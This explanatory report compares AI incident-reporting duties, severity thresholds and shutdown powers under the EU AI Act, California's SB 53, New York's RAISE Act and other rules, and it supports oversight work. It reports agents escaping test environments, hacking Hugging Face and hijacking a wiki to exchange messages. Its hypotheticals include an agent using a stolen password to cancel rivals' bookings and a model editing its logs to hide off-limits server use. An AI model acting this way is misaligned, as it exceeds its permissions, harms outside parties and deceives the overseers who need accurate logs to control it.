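# Incident reporting, severity scales and shutdown powers in EU, US and Chinese AI regulation

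## What are incident reports, severity scales and shutdown powers, and which rules are in force?

Governments use incident reports, severity scales and shutdown powers when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done harm or come close to it. In an incident report, a company tells a public authority what went wrong. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to do so. A severity scale is a set of levels, each with its own criteria, used to grade an incident and choose a response. A shutdown power is legal authority to order a company to restrict, suspend, withdraw or switch off an AI system.

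Incident reporting, severity scales and shutdown powers all predate AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and sets out seven choices that shape any reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far a risk must have turned into harm before it is reported, how the authority enforces reporting, whether reporters may stay anonymous, and what happens after a report comes in.

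The European Union, three US states and China have all made such choices, some in laws written for AI and some in older cybersecurity law. The subject drew wide attention in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) describe alarmed governments moving to fill the gaps that the break-ins exposed.

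### A chain of report, grade and halt

Incident reports, severity scales and shutdown powers depend on one another. An authority learns what happened from a report, a severity scale is used to rate how much it matters, and a shutdown power lets someone act on it. According to draft guidelines on incident reporting from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, reports let market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, take corrective measures in time. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. The same article ties the company's reporting deadline to the severity of the incident, so some grading happens before the report is sent.

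Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book space at ports. One evening the agent finds the schedule full, so it uses a password from an old file to enter a port's booking system and, without being told to, starts cancelling rivals' slots. If the law requires a report only after a death or a breakdown of critical infrastructure, the company may lawfully say nothing, and an official with full power to stop the agent never learns of the problem. If the official gets a report but has no severity scale, the report waits behind two hundred others, most of them about minor chatbot errors. If the official has both but can only impose fines, the agent keeps cancelling slots while lawyers prepare the case.

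California officials said that the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents of the AI company OpenAI did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the think tank GovAI. A reporting threshold is a severity scale with a single step, and the company is usually the first to apply it. If the company decides that an event falls below the threshold, officials who would have graded it differently can do so only if they hear of it some other way.

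### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An authority can compare reports only if their writers mean the same thing by "incident". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed definitions for this purpose, and the Commission aims to align the EU's monitoring with the OECD's framework where it can. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases the OECD's definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm.

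An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development or use of an AI system, or its malfunction, leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
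- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of the same harms but has not. Near misses, which the OECD describes as events that could have led to an incident, count as hazards.

The definition of harm is broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and an organisation's financial or reputational losses count as harm to property. Harm can also arise during a system's development, before wide deployment. The freight agent therefore causes an AI incident as soon as a rival loses money on a cancelled slot. If the port's staff had blocked the stolen password a minute earlier, the same behaviour would have been a near miss, which counts as a hazard.

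Perset and Aranda also define two levels above the plain incident. A serious AI incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. These levels resemble a severity scale, but no response is attached to any of them, and each country may decide what "serious" means. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to the definitions, lists other factors that would help grade an incident: how many people or organisations the harm affects, whether it can be reversed, and whether it could happen again.

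The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible items of information about an incident to 29, seven of which are mandatory within the framework. It states that the framework gives no specific guidelines on preventive or corrective action after an incident. This is intended to let countries share a report form and still respond in their own ways.

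In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for developers who train and test advanced agents. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the controls that confine its task or preserve human oversight. The definition does not require harm to outsiders. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

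The two approaches classify the same event differently. An agent that escapes its test environment, looks around and damages nothing would be at most a hazard under the OECD's approach, but could already be an incident under the American agencies' approach. Rules that apply only after harm occurs will miss such events, which give the earliest warning that a developer's controls have failed.

### Models and systems, builders and users

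An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is built around a model and adds instructions, a user interface, stored passwords and connections to other software. In the freight example, the model might be a general-purpose language model that can write letters or computer code as well as book cargo. The system is the booking agent, and only the system has the connections needed to cancel anything. Either the model or the system may cause a failure.

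EU law treats AI systems and general-purpose models separately. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the AI Act, shows a scope article that lists the companies offering each as distinct cases. A company offering one of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline as "without undue delay". Reports about high-risk systems, meaning those with listed sensitive uses or a safety role in a regulated product, normally go to a national authority.

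The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, moved part of that border. The AI Office now supervises a system as well as the model inside it when the same company or corporate group made both, with exceptions that include systems in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The AI Office would therefore handle the freight agent's case if the model's developer had also built the agent, but a national authority would handle it if an independent software house had built the agent on another company's model, even if the agent behaved identically.

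Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses a system in its work. Here the software house is the provider and the freight company is the deployer. Article 73 requires the provider to report, although the deadline can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deployer tends to see the damage first, while the provider is better placed to explain it, so a timely report depends on the two talking to each other. American state laws focus on developers, particularly the *frontier developer*, a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computation.

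A developer that tests an unreleased model on its own machines is both the builder and the user. Several of the 2026 incidents arose during testing. Article 73 fits such cases badly because it covers systems "placed on the Union market", and an unreleased model has not reached any customer.

### Authority to halt and ability to halt

A regulator with a shutdown power can order a company to shut down a system, but the company's engineers have to carry out the order. Under the July 2026 amendment, the AI Office can order corrective action on the systems it supervises, including withdrawal or recall from the market. If a company refuses, the Office can impose penalty payments for each day of delay, but the software keeps running until someone with access to it turns it off.

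Whether anyone has such access depends on how the company released the system. The company can cut off customers who use it through the company's website. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others may hold copies that an order to the original developer does not affect. Legislators in the European Union acknowledged this difference in a passage of the amendment about tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. They referred to providers that keep "effective control" through a platform or web interface, and asked that corrective measures take account of how a system was distributed, giving open-source release as the example.

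A system can also be stopped when no official has the authority to order it, because a developer can stop its own agent without permission. The American guidance relies on this when, as Hoefer reports, it asks companies to strengthen their controls before they let a system resume operation. The guidance is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to require a pause.

### What is law and what is guidance

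Much of the AI regulation that people still call draft is now law. The amendment to the EU's AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. California's statute on frontier developers, SB 53, already applies, and New York and Illinois have passed their own. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued as a draft in 2023, have applied since November 2025.

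| Instrument | Status on 6 December 2026 | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 (incident reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk) | In force | 2 August 2025 |
| EU: AI Act, Commission powers over general-purpose models | In force | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 75 and 75a (AI Office powers over certain systems) | In force | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, powers of national market surveillance authorities | In force | 2 August 2026 |
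| EU: AI Act, Article 73 (incident reports on high-risk systems) | Adopted but not yet applied | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU: Commission guidance on Article 73 | Draft | None |
| EU: General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | July 2025 |
| US: Export Control Reform Act | In force | August 2018 |
| US: NIST, NSA and CISA practices on incidents in training and evaluation | Voluntary | October 2026 |
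| US, California: SB 53 | In force | January 2026 |
| US, New York: RAISE Act | Adopted but not yet applied | January 2027 |
| US, Illinois: SB 315 | Adopted but not yet applied | January 2027 |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | In force | June 2017; amended from January 2026 |
| China: Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | In force | August 2023 |
| China: Measures on National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting | In force | November 2025 |
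| China: practice guide on emergency response for generative AI, from the standards committee TC260 | Voluntary | 2025 |

Many published guides give an earlier date for Article 73 than the entry here. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, including for Article 73. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Read together, these provisions mean that Article 73 binds nobody until December 2027. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists a full roll-out by 2 August 2027, which is a year too early under the amended law.

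A rule can also be in force without an authority ready to enforce it. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only once a member state has set up its authority.

Some of what companies follow is only guidance. The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. It has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which would cover many of the 2026 cases, but Fischer and Presta note that this reading is not binding. The July amendment describes the legal effect of the Act's codes of practice as "limited", and following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the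 Act.

The gap between what officials say and what the law requires is even wider in the US. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout.

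## What must AI companies report in the EU, and how fast?

In December 2026, EU law requires only a small group of AI companies to report incidents. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 73, which covers providers of high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency patients, does not yet apply. Article 73 sets deadlines in days, but Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay", so developers look to a voluntary code of practice for specific deadlines.

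### Which harms count as a serious incident

Both duties depend on the term *serious incident*. Article 3(49) of the Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
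- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident", and it sets no threshold for "serious". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has broadly criticised the definition because vague or undefined terms cause confusion when companies try to build reporting procedures. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an article written shortly before the Act became final, notes that a company has to judge an incident serious before the reporting process starts, and that it is unclear how different companies could apply that threshold consistently.

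According to DLA Piper, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) aims to clarify vague terms, separate the duties of providers from those of deployers, and explain how Article 73 fits with other EU reporting duties.

Under the Commission's proposed test, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the incident. The system can also cause harm indirectly, through a human decision. For example, it may misread a medical scan and lead a physician who relies on it to choose the wrong treatment, which injures the patient. The Commission would exclude harm that users caused through wrong and unexpected use.

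The bar for "serious" varies with the kind of harm. It is fairly low for health, where a hospital stay or a temporary impairment of a bodily function can be enough. Property damage must leave the item unfit for its intended purpose and should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The bar is high for critical infrastructure, because the disruption must also be irreversible. The Commission's examples include records that nobody can restore and a power substation that would take years to replace. A two-day blackout that engineers fully repair would probably not qualify, although any deaths it caused would count separately.

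Under the Commission's reading of the clause on fundamental rights, companies would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission argues that without this limit, authorities would receive many reports that call for no action.

This answers only part of the industry's complaint. The draft does not define "large scale" with a number, and its examples do not fit together well. The passage on indirect causation includes one person who loses a loan because of a faulty credit score, a case that seems far too small for the large-scale test. Several lists in the draft end in an ellipsis. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting* asked companies and others for practical examples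 and for issues that still needed clarifying.

Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, 2025). The European Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. It appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the definitions above could still change.

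### From incident to report under Article 73

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider reports an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. If the provider does not know where it occurred, the Commission's draft uses the deployer's place of business. The July 2026 amendment adds an exception: providers report to the AI Office if it supervises their system because one corporate group made both the system and the model inside it. The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country.

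The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. At the latest, the report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The two-day limit also covers a *widespread infringement*, roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The Commission reads Article 73 as applying to such a breach only if it is also a serious incident.

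Because few companies will understand a failure within two days, Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The Commission's draft recommends doing so when it is not yet clear whether a disruption is irreversible. The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025) is a draft form for high-risk systems. It ends by stating that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident, so a provider can report early without conceding fault on the form.

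After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action, preserve the evidence and cooperate with the authorities. Article 73 forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first. The European Commission would also apply this rule to software updates, configuration changes and anything that overwrites training data, disables monitoring tools or modifies log files. Engineers who want to patch a dangerous system at once do not need permission, but they must notify the authority before they start.

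Deployers, such as hospitals or banks that use an AI system, have their own duty under Article 26(5). A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations, including reporting the incident.

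### What the Digital Omnibus did to the dates

Article 73 binds no providers until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in regulated products, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. But legislators did not change Article 73's own start date, and this has led to conflicting advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), an entry in a tracker of digital laws, lists serious-incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026), writing when legislators agreed the deal, included incident reporting among the high-risk duties that would move to late 2027.

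The tracker follows the date in the statute, but Pinsent Masons gives the better guide to what companies must do.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could sell a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to report an incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

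The Omnibus also removed machinery from the scope of Article 73 by moving it to a list of products, alongside cars and aircraft, that have their own safety laws. The Commission's 2025 draft still lists machinery as covered by Article 73, so any final version will need to correct this.

### General-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces Article 55(1)(c), which requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply.

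Article 55 sets no deadline in days, and it relies on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for AI systems rather than models. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". The word "development" suggests that the duty can arise before a model is released, though lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers unreleased models.

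The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies the missing detail (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Its chapter on safety and security sets a maximum time for the first report, except in exceptional circumstances. The limits mostly match those in Article 73:

| Harm | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
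| Widespread infringement that is also a serious incident | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's five-day limit covers cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights, and *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a high-risk system's break-in to another company's network would have to be reported under Article 73 only if it led to one of the listed harms. A developer that follows the Code would report a serious breach without waiting for evidence of a death or property damage.

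The deadlines also start at different points. Under Article 73, the outer limit runs from awareness of the incident, and the deployer's awareness can start it. Under the Code, it runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer may be several companies removed from the person harmed, so it may learn of its model's part weeks after the event and still report on time. To shorten that delay, signatories agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to tell users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents to the developer.

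The first report must cover:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- what material exists on the model's role;
- what the developer has done or will do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Signatories can submit a root cause analysis later, with a description of the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed. They can also submit patterns from their monitoring later, including data on near misses. They send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They keep the records for at least five years.

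An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. There is no deadline for resolving an incident. A developer could keep a difficult case open for a year without sending the AI Office a final report, as long as it sent updates every four weeks.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, which Digital Policy Alert describes as a way to show compliance with Article 55. Because the deadlines depend on whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, act legal would have expected the template to have a clear field for this.

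### Signatories and everyone else

Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may demonstrate compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories and non-signatories have the same legal duty under Article 55 to report without undue delay, but only signatories commit to the Code's deadlines in days. They can cite that commitment as evidence of compliance.

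If a developer that signed the Code reports 12 days after learning that its model contributed to a death, it has missed a limit it accepted and will find it hard to argue that the delay was reasonable. If the developer did not sign, the AI Office has to show that 12 days was undue delay in the circumstances. The Office could use the Code as a benchmark for what careful developers do, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of developers worldwide. In both cases a breach of the Act depends on Article 55, because the Code is voluntary.

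Outsiders can rarely check whether a report was on time. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, but he did say that companies have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take.

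The AI Office may settle many disputes over timing in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises a Commission document in which officials say they rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and expect these to intensify after August 2026.

### A worked example: a death in an emergency department

Suppose a software vendor starts selling a triage system in early 2028. The system reads a nurse's notes and ranks patients by urgency, and the vendor has built it on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. We assume for now that the system is not a medical device.

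One Monday the system ranks a man with chest pain as low priority. The nurse follows the ranking, and the man dies in the waiting room. Under the Commission's draft, the nurse's decision does not break the causal link between the ranking and the death. The draft gives a very similar example, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor misses the condition.

1. **Day 1.** If the hospital identified the problem on Monday, it informs the vendor by Tuesday under the draft's 24-hour reading, and then the market surveillance authority.
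2. **By day 10.** The vendor reports to the authority in the country where the man died. If it suspects a causal link on day 3, it must report then. It keeps the logs intact and investigates.
3. **Day 20.** The vendor's engineers find that the underlying model misread the notes, and they tell the model's developer. Nothing in Article 73 required them to do so.
4. **By day 30.** If the developer has signed the Code and first learned of its model's role on day 20, it has until now to report to the AI Office. If it has not signed, it must report without undue delay.
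5. **Afterwards.** A signatory sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The national authority could therefore learn of the death almost three weeks before the AI Office hears from the developer, even though both companies met their deadlines. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents immediately, which should narrow the gap. But the vendor's early report may not identify the model as the cause, and other hospitals may be using different products built on the same model.

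If one company had made both the model and the triage system, it would send both reports to the AI Office. It would also find it harder to claim that it learned late of the model's role.

If the triage system is a medical device, as software that guides medical decisions often is, Article 73(10) limits the vendor's reports under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. The vendor would report the death under medical-device law instead. This limit does not apply to reports under Article 55, so the model developer's report to the AI Office could be the only report of the death under the AI Act.

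If the man had died in December 2026, the vendor would not have had to report it under Article 73, but Article 55 would still have applied to the model's developer. The same would be true of a death in 2028 if the vendor had put the system on the market before December 2027 and never significantly changed its design. If the system was intended for public authorities, the vendor's exemption would end in August 2030.

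### Overlap with data protection and cybersecurity law

An AI incident can also be a data breach or a cybersecurity incident, and the laws on those are faster. Their main deadlines are:

| Law | Who reports, and what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data report breaches of it | 72 hours, where feasible |
| NIS2 Directive | Essential and important organisations, in sectors such as energy and health, report significant incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification |
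| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) | Critical organisations report significant disruptions of essential services | 24 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report |

The newest duties, under the Cyber Resilience Act, have applied since 11 September 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes an online platform where a manufacturer reports once. The platform forwards the report to ENISA and to the national cybersecurity teams of the countries where the product is available. The factsheet does not list the AI Office among the recipients.

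To limit double reporting, Article 73(9) narrows the duty for certain high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Those providers report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission applies this to AI used in water, gas, heating and electricity networks, because NIS2 and the CER Directive cover those sectors. In one of its examples, a system that rations electricity systematically cuts off low-income areas. The provider would report the discrimination under the AI Act, while the other laws would cover the disruption.

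The Commission's reading may leave a gap. Article 73(9) depends on the duties of the *provider*, but NIS2 and the CER Directive often bind the network operator, which is usually the deployer. If the provider is a software vendor with no equivalent duty of its own, the article's wording does not reduce what it must report. The Commission's reading would still exempt it from reporting an irreversible blackout, the kind of event for which legislators chose the two-day limit. The Commission has promised to clarify later how the AI Act fits with other reporting laws.

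## What must AI companies report in the United States?

As of December 2026, California is the only US state where a frontier AI law already requires developers to report incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the White House has issued only a demand not backed by statute and a set of voluntary practices. If an AI agent broke into another company's network today without injuring anyone, its developer might not have to report it to any US authority.

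### What counts as a critical safety incident in California

California's SB 53 binds frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every *critical safety incident* that concerns such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill became law, lists the events that qualify:

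- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

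Only SB 53's deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. The law does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is injured. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft.

Two of the clauses depend on the term *catastrophic risk*, which has a high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

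- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk, as the committee sets it out, requires both the threshold of harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct. A model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could also cause deaths, injuries or damage on the scale above. Some summaries make the definition look broader. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the threshold and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, so that evading control would be enough on its own.

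The definition excludes a fall in share prices, lawful activity by the federal government, and information from a model if much the same information is already public. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

A frontier developer might run experiments overnight with an unreleased model and discover the next morning that the model has been editing its own activity log to hide its use of an off-limits server. The model deceived its developer outside any test designed to provoke deception. Under SB 53, the developer still has to decide whether the edited log demonstrates a materially increased risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The safety team might think it obviously does, while the company's lawyers might argue that unauthorized server use and an edited log are too far removed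 from mass casualties. SB 53 gives no method for resolving this disagreement, and the company makes the initial decision.

If the same model had openly broken into a hospital's network and left an accurate log, the deception clause would not apply. The developer would have to report the break-in only if it injured someone or led to a catastrophe. This explains how California officials could conclude that the Hugging Face breach did not require a report.

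Legislators narrowed the scope late in the process. According to the committee, they limited some incident categories to events that actually result in harm, one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits beginning in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties under SB 53

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This authority does not have to be Cal OES.

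SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and every kind of critical safety incident except deception requires harm to have already occurred. A developer that realises its model is about to injure someone for the first time therefore has no 24-hour duty, unless the model has also deceived it in the way the law describes.

The report itself can be brief. Cal OES's reporting channel must ask for:

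- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies;
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but the law does not require it to. The reporting section also does not require a root cause analysis or the preservation of logs, both of which the European rules require. Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must, however, publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

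The question about internal use matters because SB 53 applies whether or not a model has been released. An incident inside the developer's own offices counts if it meets the definition. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn about a worrying tendency from these summaries before it leads to an incident.

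Members of the public, such as the victim of an intrusion, can also report critical safety incidents directly to Cal OES. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. They must reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law's disclosure rules. Such an employee could use this route if they think the company wrongly classified an event as too minor to report.

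Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. These reports may be hard to make informative. Few companies train models of this size, and critical safety incidents should be rare, so even modest detail could identify the developer.

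The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report breaks the law without risking this fine. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share.

### New York and Illinois

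New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Many guides to the act are out of date because they describe the bill that the legislature passed in 2025. That version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that kept the 72-hour deadline but brought the act's definitions close to California's and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

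| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES | January 2026 |
| California: SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

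New York's officials will hear of much the same incidents as California's, but up to 12 days earlier. A harmless escape or a break-in that injures nobody falls below the reporting threshold in both states.

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's SB 53, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks that California inspired. California lets developers design their own safety practices, and government bodies then check what the developers claim. The report's list of California's remaining tasks includes making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

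### What existing federal and state laws cover

US law places no general duty on AI companies to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour, including deception and alarming new capabilities, before it causes concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, "Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?", Reuters, 2026). Members of Congress have introduced bills to change this.

Older laws on cybersecurity, personal data and securities would still catch some AI incidents:

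| Rule | Who must report, and when | Would it cover an agent's break-in at another company? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Public companies, within four business days of judging a cybersecurity incident material to investors | Possibly, if the break-in is material to a public company whose own systems the agent compromised |
| Data breach laws in all 50 states | Companies that suffer a breach of certain personal information; details vary by state | Only if the agent exposed such information |
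| Federal laws for sectors such as healthcare and finance | Certain companies, when a breach compromises personal information | Only if the agent exposed such information |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure, within 72 hours | Not yet, because the duty awaits a final rule |

Most of these rules place the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data were compromised. That suits an ordinary hack, because the criminal will not report it. When the intruder is a developer's own AI agent, the developer may know more about the event than the victim does, but these rules often leave reporting to the victim. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary federal document, distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents,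 in which a system or information is the target.

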